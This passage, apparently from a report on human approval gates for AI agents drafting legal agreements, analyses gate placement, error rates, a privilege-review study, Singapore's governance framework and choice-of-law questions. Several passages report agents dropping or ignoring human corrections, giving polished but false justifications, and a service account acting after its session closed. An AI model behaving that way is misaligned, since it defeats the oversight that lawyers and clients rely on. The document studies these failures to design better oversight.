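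Adding up errors gives a void non-compete the same weight as a misspelt name. A firm can correct for this by multiplying each term in the sum by the severity of the error, which further strengthens the case for gates on jurisdiction and signature.

The formula also treats every mistake caught at the gate as fixed, and *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In its experiments, software checked the numbers that one AI agent handed to the next and passed corrections along. The checks caught 266 errors, but in 87 of those cases a later agent dropped the correction, which left a gap in the report. Similarly, if a lawyer changes Texas to California at the gate, the agent could ignore her edit and still draft a Texas clause, so the final reviewer should check for one.

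The same experiments compared checks at different points in the chain. Without checks, 60.7 percent of the errors survived to the end. A single check after the last agent left 58.4 percent, and checks at every handover left 16.2 percent. The paper attributes the difference to timing alone, but the check at the end could only detect errors, because no agent was left to fix them. A lawyer doing a final review can send the draft back, so the comparison understates how useful her review can be.

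### What the gate costs in time

Suppose each gate review takes 0.1 hour (six minutes), correcting a jurisdiction error at the gate takes another 0.25 hour, and redoing the agreement after the final review takes 4 hours.

Under final review alone, the lawyer finds 2.4 of the six jurisdiction errors in 100 matters and spends 9.6 hours redoing those agreements. With the gate, she spends 12.7 hours: 10 on gate reviews, 1.3 correcting the 5.1 errors she finds there, and 1.4 on the few she finds at final review. The gate therefore takes 3.1 more hours and stops 3.1 more errors from getting past review. Most firms would accept about one extra hour per error to keep a void clause out of a client's agreement.

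The time needed to avoid each escape depends heavily on the agent's error rate. If the agent got the jurisdiction wrong in 2 percent of matters instead of 6, each escape avoided would take about seven and a half hours, because the lawyer would still review all 100 matters but find far fewer mistakes. At an error rate just under 9 percent, the gate would save as much time in rework as it takes in review. A firm that installs a gate for a weak agent should therefore redo this calculation when it switches to a better one.

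Zhou and colleagues timed 48 participants as they supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant worked once with checks at points chosen by the scheduling software and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from about 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54 percent. These checks saved about 29 percent when the agent's error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. Participants also spent 38 percent less time on each check because they only had to consider the most recent steps.

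The pattern favours a gate at the jurisdiction step over one just before the end, but the percentages may not carry over to law. Waiting for the agent to work took up 78 percent of the time in the experiment, whereas a lawyer saves time mainly by not reading the agreement twice. The tasks also had clear right answers, which legal decisions often lack. They often involve trade-offs like one in the preliminary study, where participants sometimes failed to identify a bad hotel booking because the hotel cost slightly more but had better transport links.

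### Inspection stations on a production line

Manufacturers have studied the same problem for decades. A factory can test a product once before shipping or after selected stages, and each test costs money. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) treats both the amount and the location of inspection as variables and finds that the cheapest plan lies at an extreme. *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (Trippi, 1968) explains this as inspecting either every item or none at each possible point. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (White, 1966) reaches a similar result, under certain conditions, for a line that ends with a final inspection.

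This makes the calculation manageable. For every pair of stages i and j, Trippi calculates the cost of placing the next inspection at stage j if the last one was at stage i, then finds the sequence of inspections with the lowest total cost for the whole line. The scheduling software of Zhou and colleagues uses much the same method but counts seconds of a user's time instead of dollars.

Trippi also explains why testing early can be better than testing late. An assembly is easy to test until its outer casing goes on, and perhaps impossible to test afterwards. Any further work on a part that is already useless is also wasted. *When to Inspect!* (Tang and Tang, 1996) gives similar rules, including to inspect after steps that often produce defects, before costly steps, and before steps that hide defects. Drafting the separation agreement is a step of the last kind, because it hides the mistaken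 choice of Texas law.

Some early models assume that inspectors never miss a defect, which no law firm can assume. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* drops this assumption and finds that cases still usually, but not always, divide neatly into those to inspect and those to leave alone. According to *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, a known and constant rate of inspector error can change both the number and position of inspection stations, while variation around that rate matters little. For a law firm, this suggests estimating the average catch rates g and f before considering how much a lawyer's performance varies.

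The analogy fails when an item is faulty. *Optimizing the Quality Control Station Configuration* (Penn and Raviv, 2004) assumes that the factory throws the item away. In its example of four machines, a test after the first one cuts the expected amount of unfinished work in the system by 46 percent, partly because bad items no longer queue for the later machines. A firm can't discard a client's matter, so the corrected file goes back into the queue. The paper also assumes that a station can detect defects from all earlier stages equally well, while the illustrative final reviewer catches 80 percent of drafting errors and only 40 percent of jurisdiction errors.

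In Trippi's model, the total cost changes only a little when the inspection points are somewhat off their best positions. A firm working with guesses for p, g and f therefore probably loses little by placing a gate one step too early or late, provided the decision is still easy to see there.

Spacing checkpoints evenly is a reasonable rule for saving records of an agent's work, but not for deciding where a lawyer should stop the agent. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) tested how accurately a failure could be traced back to the step that caused it. In a 20-step process with three checkpoints, even spacing cut the worst-case error by 40 to 47 percent compared with bunched or random spacing.

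### Stopping every matter or only some

A fixed gate stops every matter at the same step. This follows the factory rule of inspecting all items or none, which suits items that look alike until someone tests them. A law firm, however, usually knows something about a matter beforehand, such as that the employee lives in one state and his contract names another. A triggered gate stops only matters that meet a condition, so the firm can use one to inspect every matter with that mismatch and none of the others.

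With a triggered gate, some errors never reach the lawyer. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives a formula for such errors in AI workflows where a smaller screening model decides what a larger model reviews. If a share π of the work needs correction and the screener sends a share r of the faulty items for review, then a share π(1 − r) of all the work is faulty and passes without review. By the same reasoning, the lawyer's catch rate g in the escaped-error formula becomes r × g at a triggered gate.

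Suppose a trigger for mismatched states stops 70 percent of the matters with a jurisdiction error and 10 percent of the sound ones, and the other illustrative figures stay the same.

| Per 100 matters | Gate reviews | Hours spent on gate reviews and jurisdiction errors | Escaped errors, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final review alone | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Triggered gate | 14 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Fixed gate | 100 | 12.7 | 6.5 |

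The triggered gate prevents about two-thirds as many escaped errors as the fixed gate, with a seventh of the interruptions, and saves time compared with having no gate. Switching from the triggered gate to the fixed one prevents roughly one more escaped error but takes 6.6 more hours. The extra time may be worth it for an executive with a large severance payment, but probably isn't for a standard agreement. If a poor trigger stopped only 30 percent of the faulty matters, 8.7 errors would escape.

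Fewer interruptions might also keep the lawyer more alert, although her catch rate at the gate is 85 percent in both rows. A fixed gate is also more practical because nobody has to design a trigger or check that it still works. It therefore makes more sense for filing and signature, where one missed error can do lasting harm.

### A simulated privilege review

Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, tested a triggered gate on decisions about whether documents are privileged. Releasing a privileged document by mistake can waive the privilege. When the agent's uncertainty is high enough, it suspends its work and waits for an attorney, so the design is a gate even though the title says "on the loop".

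The study used 5,000 synthetic documents, which two attorneys had labelled as privileged or not. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each document ten times independently, and the software estimated the agent's uncertainty by measuring how much the ten labels varied. If the variation exceeded a threshold, the document went to an attorney. The researchers tried three thresholds and compared them with an agent that never stopped for attorney review and with attorneys who reviewed everything.

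| Condition in Sinha and colleagues' study | Documents sent to an attorney | Privileged documents wrongly released |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0% | 8.3% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% |
| Full manual review | 100% | 0.4% |

At the middle threshold, wrongful releases fell from 8.3 to 3.2 percent, while attorneys saw fewer than a quarter of the documents. Additional review had quickly diminishing returns. Sending the most uncertain 12.4 percent of documents to an attorney lowered the rate by 3.2 percentage points, whereas raising the share from 47.9 to 100 percent lowered it by only 1.3 points.

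The paper claims that the gated agent saves an estimated 76 percent of attorney hours "at comparable PWR", where PWR, or privilege-waiver risk, is the rate of wrongful release. But the two rates aren't comparable. The gated agent's is 3.2 percent (confidence interval 2.5 to 3.9), eight times the attorneys' 0.4 percent (0.1 to 0.8), and the intervals don't overlap. In a case with 1,000 privileged documents, the gated agent would release 32 of them and the attorneys 4, and a single email with the client's legal strategy may be enough to damage the case.

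The study also doesn't show whether approval gates work better than final review, because it had no arm in which an attorney checked the agent's finished privilege log (the list of withheld documents and the reasons for withholding them). The manual arm can't substitute for one, because attorneys there reviewed every document themselves. A fair comparison would allot equal attorney hours to checking the finished log in one arm and reviewing the uncertain documents in the other.

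The threshold may not account for all of the result, because the agent had other safeguards, such as a check on its plan and a test run before each action, and Sinha and colleagues didn't measure these separately. They also report a recall of 0.74 for the agent alone. If recall here means the share of privileged documents the agent recognised, it missed 26 percent of them, which doesn't fit with the figure of 8.3 percent wrongly released. They don't explain the difference. They call the results preliminary and note that synthetic documents may be simpler than real ones.

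When an agent classifying documents worked alone, its first error came on average at step 3.2 of 7.8, so more than half the steps typically came after it. This is consistent with placing approval gates early, but the pattern may not hold for an agent that drafts agreements.

### Why confident errors pass

A confidence trigger like the one in the privilege study detects disagreement among repeated classifications of the same document. If the ten classifications split five and five, disagreement is at its maximum for two labels, and the document goes to an attorney. If all ten are the same, disagreement is zero and no threshold will send the document to an attorney, even when all ten are wrong.

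Ten runs of one model aren't independent, so they can all make the same mistake. An agent that treats a contract's choice of law as settling the question will probably record Texas in all ten, because it applies the same false rule to the Texas clause each time. Sinha and colleagues list a related failure, the "Fluency Trap", in which an agent gives a polished justification for an action that can't work. They also warn in general about confident explanations of incorrect classifications, which are the errors their trigger is least likely to stop.

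An approval gate triggered by the agent's own confidence will miss some errors even if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that about 97 percent of the answers it gives with 97 percent confidence are right. If it has that confidence in 900 of 1,000 matters, about 27 of the 900 will be wrong, and a gate that stops only matters below 95 percent confidence will catch none of them. Making the agent ask for approval more readily helps only with errors it has some doubt about.

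A firm can catch more errors by also triggering the gate on facts. The trigger for mismatched states stops the Texas matter however confident the agent is, but it would miss the same error if the personnel file had an old Texas address. The firm can estimate how many errors get through by also sending the lawyer a small random sample of the other matters. If she finds three wrong jurisdictions in 100 sampled matters, the trigger is probably missing more than the firm assumed.

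### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations in any sector on where to put human approvals in agentic systems. It has no special rules for law firms. The first version dates from 22 January, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

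It describes four levels of human involvement:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over or pause it at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or when something fails, for example before a payment above a set amount.
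- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

The separation agreement with its two gates fits best at the second level. If the firm removed the jurisdiction gate and kept the one before signature, the agreement would move to the third level. At the fourth level, the employee could receive the agreement before any lawyer had read it.

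IMDA advises organisations to require approval at "significant checkpoints", and its framework gives four kinds of example. The first is high-stakes actions and decisions, such as final decisions in law or healthcare and actions that may create liability. The second is irreversible actions, such as sending communications and making payments. The third is unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its usual work. Requiring approval here amounts to a triggered gate. The fourth is limits that users set, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount. A cautious partner could use such a setting to review every agreement for a senior executive.

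The form of approval should match the decision. In its framework, IMDA recommends short approval requests that state the risk clearly, instead of long logs. A yes or no may be enough for access to a database, but a person who reviews an agent's plan should be able to edit it. For a high-risk action, the organisation can ask for written reasons. If the approver can't be reached, IMDA advises denying the action by default.

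In one of its case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation software, used similar criteria to sort its internal IT requests into tiers. It scored them on how bad a mistake would be, whether the mistake could be undone, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handled about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer's approval, and a sample was audited every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnosed the problem and an engineer had to approve the fix. The agent didn't touch the remaining 10 percent, which included security changes. A law firm can also keep an agent out of a task when no approval gate would make it safe enough.

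Neither the Dayos questions nor IMDA's examples of checkpoints cover how many later steps depend on a decision. The framework does warn elsewhere that an early mistake can spread, as when an invented stock figure leads an agent to order too much or too little. But a firm that worked only from the list of checkpoints would require approval before the separation agreement is emailed to the employee, and might let the agent choose Texas law without asking, because that choice is neither final nor irreversible. OCBC, a Singapore bank in another of IMDA's case studies, avoids this gap. Its agents draft memos on how private clients acquired their wealth, and people review the work after the agents have assessed the income documents, then approve the finished memo.

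## Approving the jurisdiction before statutes are retrieved

At the gate after step 2, the lawyer shouldn't approve a single field reading "Jurisdiction: Texas," because "jurisdiction" covers several legal questions that can have different answers for the same agreement.

### What the lawyer is deciding

Strictly speaking, jurisdiction is a court's authority to hear a case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes it from the applicable law, which the court uses to decide the dispute. For example, a judge in Los Angeles can hear a case about the separation agreement and apply Texas law to it.

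A court normally follows its own procedure even when it applies another state's substantive law (the rules that fix the parties' rights), but the line between the two can be unclear. Section 15.51 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code puts the burden of proof on the employer if the agreement containing the non-compete is mainly about personal services, and on the employee if it is mainly about something else. A separation agreement ends the services, so the burden may well fall on the employee. A California judge applying Texas law would have to decide whether to apply that rule as substantive law or disregard it as Texas procedure.

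Federal law applies in both states. If the employee is 52, a federal statute gives him 21 days to consider his waiver, and the agreement should include that period whichever state's law governs the rest. Federal law can also preempt, or displace, state law. If the severance comes from a plan covered by ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefits, some state rules about the severance may not apply.

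The lawyer also has to set the date for which the agent retrieves the law. Texas amended its non-compete law effective 1 September 2025, and a non-compete on the practice of medicine is now void against a physician dismissed by an employer without good cause. An unofficial online copy of the Texas Legislature's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 15.50*, last verified in May 2025, lists no amendment after 2009. An agent relying on that copy would quote an outdated version of the section. This wouldn't affect a software engineer's agreement, but a dismissed physician's might contain a clause that is void even under Texas law.

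### The Texas clause under choice-of-law rules

When a dispute touches more than one state, a court uses choice-of-law rules to decide which state's law governs. Courts in Texas and California generally start from section 187 of the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American case law. On a question such as the validity of a non-compete, the court applies the law named in the contract unless one of two exceptions is met. The first is that the named state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal, and the parties had no other good reason to choose it. The second is that applying the named state's law would violate a fundamental policy of another state that has a materially greater interest in the question and whose law would have governed if the contract had not named one.

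The employee's better argument rests on California's policy, because the company is in Texas and he can't argue that Texas has nothing to do with the contract. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, a contract is void to the extent that it restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints. The legislature has since written that reading into the section, which now voids employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless a listed exception applies. The main exceptions cover the sale of a business and the break-up of a partnership.

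The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) added section 16600.5, which makes such a clause unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer that enters into a contract with a void non-compete, or tries to enforce one, commits a civil violation. Employees can sue for damages or an injunction, and recover attorney's fees if they win. So once both sides sign the Texas draft, the clause could be unenforceable and the employee may also have a claim against the company.

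Texas, by contrast, enforces a non-compete under section 15.50 if it is part of an otherwise enforceable agreement and its limits on time, area and activity are reasonable and no wider than the employer's business interest requires. If the limits are too wide, Texas law requires the court to narrow them and enforce the result, but the employer gets no damages for breaches before the change. A lawyer drafting under Texas law can therefore expect a judge to narrow an overly broad clause, whereas California law would not enforce even the narrowed version.

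California Labor Code section 925 addresses the choice of Texas law. It covers contracts made, modified or extended since the start of 2017. Employers may not require people who primarily live and work in California, as a condition of employment, to give up the protection of California law or litigate a California claim elsewhere. Such a clause is voidable, so it stands until the employee has it set aside. California courts then hear the matter under California law.

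Whether section 925 helps this employee depends on facts the agent may not have. The section probably covers the Texas clause in his original contract if he had to sign it to get the job. It may not cover a new Texas clause in the separation agreement, because the company is offering severance in exchange and his employment is ending anyway. The section also doesn't apply if his own lawyer represented him in negotiating the choice of law or court. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide to California employment law, calls this exception the principal loophole.

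### How the court can change the answer

If the employee sues in California, the judge will very probably refuse to apply Texas law to the non-compete. If the company sues first in Texas, the outcome is less certain. In *DeSantis v. Wackenhut* (1990), the Texas Supreme Court applied Texas law to the non-compete of a man who worked in Houston, even though his contract named Florida law, because he worked in Texas and the state treats the enforceability of non-competes as fundamental policy. The same reasoning favours California law for an employee who works in California. But a Texas judge would first have to accept that California's interest is materially greater than that of Texas, where the employer and perhaps its customers are.

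The California Legislature declared in Senate Bill 699 that the state's policy prevails over other states' laws when someone seeks work in California, but courts elsewhere don't have to agree. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), an executive who had left for a job in California relied on section 16600.5, but a federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order enforcing his non-compete under Massachusetts law. He had moved to California only when he changed jobs, so his argument was weaker than that of someone who has worked there for years.

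For the separation agreement, the best answer at the gate is that California law probably governs the non-compete, though a Texas court might disagree. A lawyer can act on that answer, probably by advising the company to leave the clause out. The company would risk a civil violation in California by signing it, and could enforce it only by getting to a Texas court and winning there.

An agent that reads only the contract never gets this far. It finds plenty of Texas authority, even for adding a non-compete during an existing job. UTCLE's *Texas Law on Covenants Not to Compete and TUTSA* quotes the Texas Supreme Court's view that the legislature wanted to allow this if the employee receives something new in return. The agent may also set the geographic limit correctly under Texas law. According to the Texas Workforce Commission's *Conflict of Interest, Trade Secrets, Non-Competition Agreements*,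 an appeals court held in 2010 that an employer can't enforce a non-compete outside the area where the employee worked. This employee worked in California, so an agent that follows the case will limit the clause to California, where courts are most likely to void it.

### Designing the gate

The agent should bring a short set of facts to the gate, each with the document it came from:

- where the employee has lived and worked, with dates, and whether he plans to move
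- where the company is based
- the wording of the clauses on governing law and courts
- when he signed the contract and any amendment, and whether he had his own lawyer
- his occupation and date of birth
- whether he is selling shares back to the company
- the source of the severance pay and the planned signing date

Payroll tax records are a better source for an employee's place of work than the contract, which may have an outdated address. The agent should list any missing facts at the top of the screen, above its proposed answer.

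It should then propose an answer for each legal question separately, with the alternative that it considers most plausible.

| Question | Agent's proposal | Main alternative | Fact that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the non-compete | California law | Texas law, if a Texas court hears the case | He is moving away, or selling his shares |
| Other terms | Texas law, subject to California's protections for employees | California law throughout | He had no lawyer of his own |
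| Likely court, and so procedure | California | Texas | The forum clause and the date he signed it |
| Federal law | Age-waiver rules apply | ERISA may apply as well | The severance comes from a standing plan |
| Date of the law | Planned signing date | A later date | The signing slips |

The rest of the evidence bundle can fit on about two pages. It should show the Texas clause beside the employee's address, quote the operative sentences of the California and Texas sections from the official codes, and name a leading case on each side. The agent's reasons follow in a few lines. If the agent cites only the contract clause, the lawyer has a reason to reject the proposal.

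She can approve the determination as it stands, change any line, approve it provisionally, or send it back for a missing fact. She may also pass it to a California colleague. If she changes a line, a one-sentence explanation will help whoever reviews the draft later.

Her decision becomes a record that the agent uses for its search, and the software has to hold the search until that record exists. It might read: "Non-compete: California. Other terms: Texas, checked against California employee protections. Federal law: include. Law as of: planned signing date. Assumes he has worked in California since 2021 without his own lawyer. Reopen if he moves, or if signing slips past 31 December." The 31 December condition is there because new California statutes usually take effect on 1 January.

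After that, the agent can use the state and date either as hints or as strict limits. With hints, the search software ranks California provisions higher but can still return a Texas one that resembles the question more closely. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a deployed system that uses strict limits. The system labels each document with its place, dates and subject when it enters the database, removes those that don't apply, and writes an answer only if the remaining evidence meets the question's conditions.

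Tests support limiting retrieval to the law in force on the relevant date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested software that took an "as-of" date from each question about statutes and searched only the law valid at that time. This beat every baseline, and accuracy fell substantially without the date filter. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) tested eleven models on 209 questions of French tax law that needed an earlier or future version of an article. Ordinary retrieval never found the version in force on the relevant date, and the models' average strict score was 3.0 percent, barely above the 2.7 percent they scored without retrieval. With retrieval tied to the date, the score rose to 98.3 percent. This benchmark consists of questions that were hard for all the models, so the low scores exaggerate how often everyday research goes wrong.

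A date filter works well for amendments but less well for changes made by courts. *Edwards* settled the meaning of section 16600 while its wording stayed the same. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that retrieval software should rely on an authoritative source that recognises such a change, or flag it for legal interpretation, rather than infer it silently.

### Measured errors on state law

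The hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent that Magesh and colleagues found come from a study first released in 2024, so they describe older products. The study tested claims by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that their products avoided hallucinations, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Later tests deal more directly with differences between states.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. The reference answers came from tables that attorneys at the U.S. Department of Labor spend about six months compiling.

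| Tool | Accuracy | Share of existing provisions found |
|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 100% |
| Best standard retrieval system from an earlier study | 66% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% |
| STARA, a Stanford research tool | 83% | 87% |

Of the two commercial products, Westlaw AI produced far too many false positives (596), while Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions it should have found. Omissions are worse for a jurisdiction gate, because a lawyer catches a missing provision less easily than a wrong one.

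STARA's accuracy rose to 92 percent after the researchers checked its apparent errors and found that the government attorneys had missed 135 provisions. That figure shouldn't be compared with the scores of the two commercial tools, because the researchers didn't fully check those tools' apparent errors. Some of the researchers had also helped build STARA. Westlaw's 300-character query limit also forced the team to cut the background they normally supplied with each question.

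STARA cited the wrong state in only two of its 181 apparent false positives. Old law that remains in the code was a more common problem. For example, STARA reported that Michigan calculates benefits from weekly wages, based on a rule that covers only benefit years beginning before October 2000. An approved date would let the agent discard that rule, provided the database records when each rule applies.

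In an earlier comparison of research tools by the evaluation company Vals AI, the AI tools scored 74 to 78 percent and the lawyers 69 percent. But the specialised tools did worse than ChatGPT when surveying all 50 states for a single statute, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. A tool with a good average score can therefore still be weak at multi-state work.

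Models working from memory sometimes give one state's rule when asked for another's. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked two recent models twice for three income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in every state and the District of Columbia. The models had no search tools and ran with little or no reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave another state's current figure on both attempts for 10 of the 153 items, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 25. For instance, when asked for New Mexico's limit for infants, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's, which is 405 percent of the poverty level.

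A less careful count would have given 37 and 47, because many wrong answers that matched another state's figure were the right state's figure from an earlier year or under a different reporting convention. Claude's answer of 41 percent for parents in Oklahoma is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018. When a lawyer finds a wrong rule in a research memo, the agent may have searched the correct state on the wrong date, so the approved record should list the state and the date separately.

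*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same facts under the law of California, China and Germany, with labour law among the subjects. The models could often pick the correct set of three conclusions and still fail to match each one to its legal system. They also struggled to cite the right authorities.

None of these experiments tests for the mistake in the separation agreement. Feng and the Stanford researchers named the state in each question, but the agent at step 2 has to infer it from a personnel file and a contract that indicate different states. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) comes closer by testing how models infer the place a user means. It found that the inference depends on the language of the question and can fail even when the answer is fluent and plausible. But inferring a country that a user left out is a simpler problem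 than resolving a conflict between a contract and an address.

### When the law can't be settled before research

A specialist in choice of law might object that this gate puts the work in the wrong order. The lawyer can't know that California law governs until she has read sections 16600.5 and 925 and some cases, but the gate stops the agent from retrieving statutes until the jurisdiction is approved. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* gives a European example of the same problem, in which an AI system must choose between the general regulation on courts and several special procedures. Some of those procedures leave the choice of court to national law, so the system has to read one set of rules to learn which others to read.

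The objection is right about the order, and a firm can answer much of it by splitting the search. Before the gate, the agent searches each state connected to the facts, but only for choice-of-law rules and statutes that override a contract's choice. After the lawyer has decided, it searches for everything else, such as the rules on releases, final pay and waiver periods. In the separation agreement, the first search covers two states and finds the few sections in the evidence bundle.

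In some matters, the jurisdiction will still be uncertain after that. If nobody knows whether the employee had his own lawyer, she can approve California provisionally, which lets the research start but blocks the draft from going out until she confirms. She then has to make a second decision, and everyone may forget that the approval was provisional, so the workflow should automatically raise the question again at the gate before signature.

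She can also have the agent research both states in parallel. This adds little machine time, since STARA takes about 20 minutes to filter one state's provisions and answer a batch of five questions. The lawyer's time is more expensive. If one in ten of the firm's 200 monthly agreements has two plausible states, and the second memo takes half an hour to read, parallel research on those 20 agreements adds ten hours of reading a month. Researching a second state for the other 180 would be wasteful.

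Two or three named states are probably better than a national survey. In a small test of one product, Afane and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI scored 83 percent on 24 questions when they selected three states at a time and 66 percent when they asked for all states, and half of its answers changed. The matching failures in CrossLex also suggest keeping the two analyses in separate files until the lawyer chooses. Otherwise, the agent may draft a clause with reasonable Texas limits and add a California warning underneath.

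The third remedy is to write down what would reopen the gate. The conditions should be few and specific, such as a move to another state, because the lawyer would be interrupted by every client email if any new fact could reopen the decision. Even with such a condition, the agent may have to repeat the research and the draft if the employee mentions a week later that he is moving to Texas. The firm would have had to redo that work anyway, but recording the assumption makes it more likely that somebody notices in time.

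### When approval hides the right statute

Suppose the lawyer reads the Texas clause, overlooks the address and approves Texas. Without a gate, a broad search about a remote employee in California might have found section 16600.5 by luck, but a strict filter removes every California provision first. Checking that enough evidence remains won't catch the error, because there is plenty of Texas law on non-competes. The memo then reaches the final reviewer with a lawyer's approval attached, so the firm should assume in its escaped-error calculation that she will miss most of these errors too.

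Approving the right jurisdiction can do similar damage if the filter is too narrow. An agent that searches only "California" will miss the federal waiver period. In the Stanford test, STARA missed 69 provisions, 24 of them on two questions. The researchers attributed these largely to keyword filters, which had sometimes discarded relevant provisions because a state used unusual wording. They had also limited the search to statutes, so STARA couldn't find rules on part-time work that Utah, Oregon and Nevada keep in regulations or policy documents.

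The lawyer should therefore approve a state and a date but leave the choice of code chapters and keywords open. Federal law and regulations should stay in the search unless she removes them. A list of permitted sections written from memory would be a poor filter, because even the government's own attorneys missed many provisions.

The agent can also run one small search outside the filter to check whether the law of the state where the employee works would void any clause in the draft. The agent should send the result to the lawyer but keep it out of the draft, so that the draft doesn't mix the two states' rules. In the Texas matter, this search would return section 16600 and reopen the gate. Like the trigger for mismatched states, the search fails if the personnel file still shows an old Texas address.

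## Approving the draft before it goes out for signature

After California law is approved for the non-compete, the agent does its research, leaves the clause out and drafts the rest of the separation agreement. It stops again before step 6. The lawyer then has to decide whether the draft is right, who may receive it, and who may sign it and in what order.

### From a frozen draft to a released one

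The software first freezes the draft by saving a version that neither the agent nor a colleague can change. Otherwise an associate might still be correcting clause 7 while the partner approves it.

It then compares the frozen version with the firm's template, the client's instructions and the record from the jurisdiction gate. The template shows which standard wording the agent changed or left out. The instructions show whether the draft offers the deal the company wanted, such as twelve weeks of severance and the laptop returned by the end of the month. The jurisdiction record shows whether the lawyer's earlier correction is still in the draft, since a later step can remove it.

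A draft can match the firm's template and still be wrong for the jurisdiction. A template from Texas probably contains a general release of claims and nothing about section 1542 of the California Civil Code. Under that section, a general release doesn't cover important claims the employee didn't know about when signing, so California lawyers usually add an express waiver of it. A draft without the waiver would still match the Texas template, and the lawyer has a reason to look for the waiver only because the jurisdiction record lists California.

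The changes and the unresolved points come next. One unresolved point may be left over from the first gate, such as a provisional assumption that the employee had no lawyer of his own. Another may be whether the bonus was paid, if the draft says it was but nobody has confirmed this with payroll.

Dates need particular care. The lawyer approved the jurisdiction on condition that the agent reopen the question if signing was delayed past 31 December. The employee has 21 days to consider his age waiver, so if the agreement goes out on 15 December, he can take until 5 January. The software should therefore check whether the last day he could sign falls after 31 December, even if everyone plans to finish before Christmas.

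The software also has to confirm that the approver is authorized. A firm might let associates approve standard agreements but reserve executives' agreements for partners, and a partner on leave may have handed her matters to someone else.

The lawyer then approves the text, the recipients, the signing order and the covering email. If the company signs first, the employee can complete the contract without anyone at the firm seeing it again. If the employee signs first, the firm can compare the returned document with the approved one before the company's officer signs. Having the employee sign first protects the company only if the agreement takes effect once both have signed. An email telling him to "sign below to accept" might be an offer that he accepts by signing, even if the officer never signs.

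Finally, the workflow releases exactly the version she approved. The software can verify this with a hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes when the file does.

### Four acts behind one button

A button labelled "Approve and send" can merge four acts that have different legal effects.

| Act | Who performs it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the wording | The lawyer | Whether the client wants this deal |
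| Authorising dispatch | The lawyer, or someone she has authorised | Whether the client has agreed to the terms |
| Consenting to the terms | The client | Whether the wording is legally sound |
| Signing | The employee and an officer of the company | Whether the officer had authority |

An opinion piece in Legal Reader treats sending a confidential attachment, signing a settlement communication and filing a court paper as actions with different consequences. It would let an agent draft an internal summary freely, but require separate approval before the agent sends or files anything. A National Law Review article on putting lawyers at the helm, written by the software vendor Filevine, recommends a "release click" from a human before any email goes to a client, opposing counsel or a court, because an agent could otherwise commit the firm to statements that nobody authorised. A release click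 is a sensible minimum, but it only controls whether a message is sent.

The lawyer's approval of a draft no longer applies if the other side changes the wording afterwards. In *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), a company lawyer who was losing his job retyped the release his employer had given him so that it no longer covered age discrimination. The employer signed it without noticing. A federal appeals court upheld an order restoring the original terms because he had concealed the change.

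An open edit can be worse for the company than a hidden one. Suppose the employee's new lawyer strikes "and its affiliates" from the release in tracked changes, and the agent accepts the edit as stylistic and sends the document to the officer. The officer signs, assuming that the firm has approved everything. Because nobody hid the change, the affiliates have probably lost their protection.

The agent can send a correctly worded agreement to the wrong person. If two employees at the company have the same name and the agent picks the wrong address, a colleague learns about the dismissal and the severance.

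A less obvious mistake is to send it to the right man's work mailbox after the company has closed his account. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that most states have enacted, an electronic record normally counts as sent only if it goes to a system that the recipient uses or has designated for such records, and from which he can retrieve it. The company could hardly claim that his 21 days had started. The lawyer's screen should show the actual addresses, because a label such as "Employee" would hide both mistakes.

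Stopping an agent may also not stop a message it has already queued. Legal Reader describes a hypothetical case in which an associate closes her session, but a service account stays active and later shares the wrong file with outside counsel.

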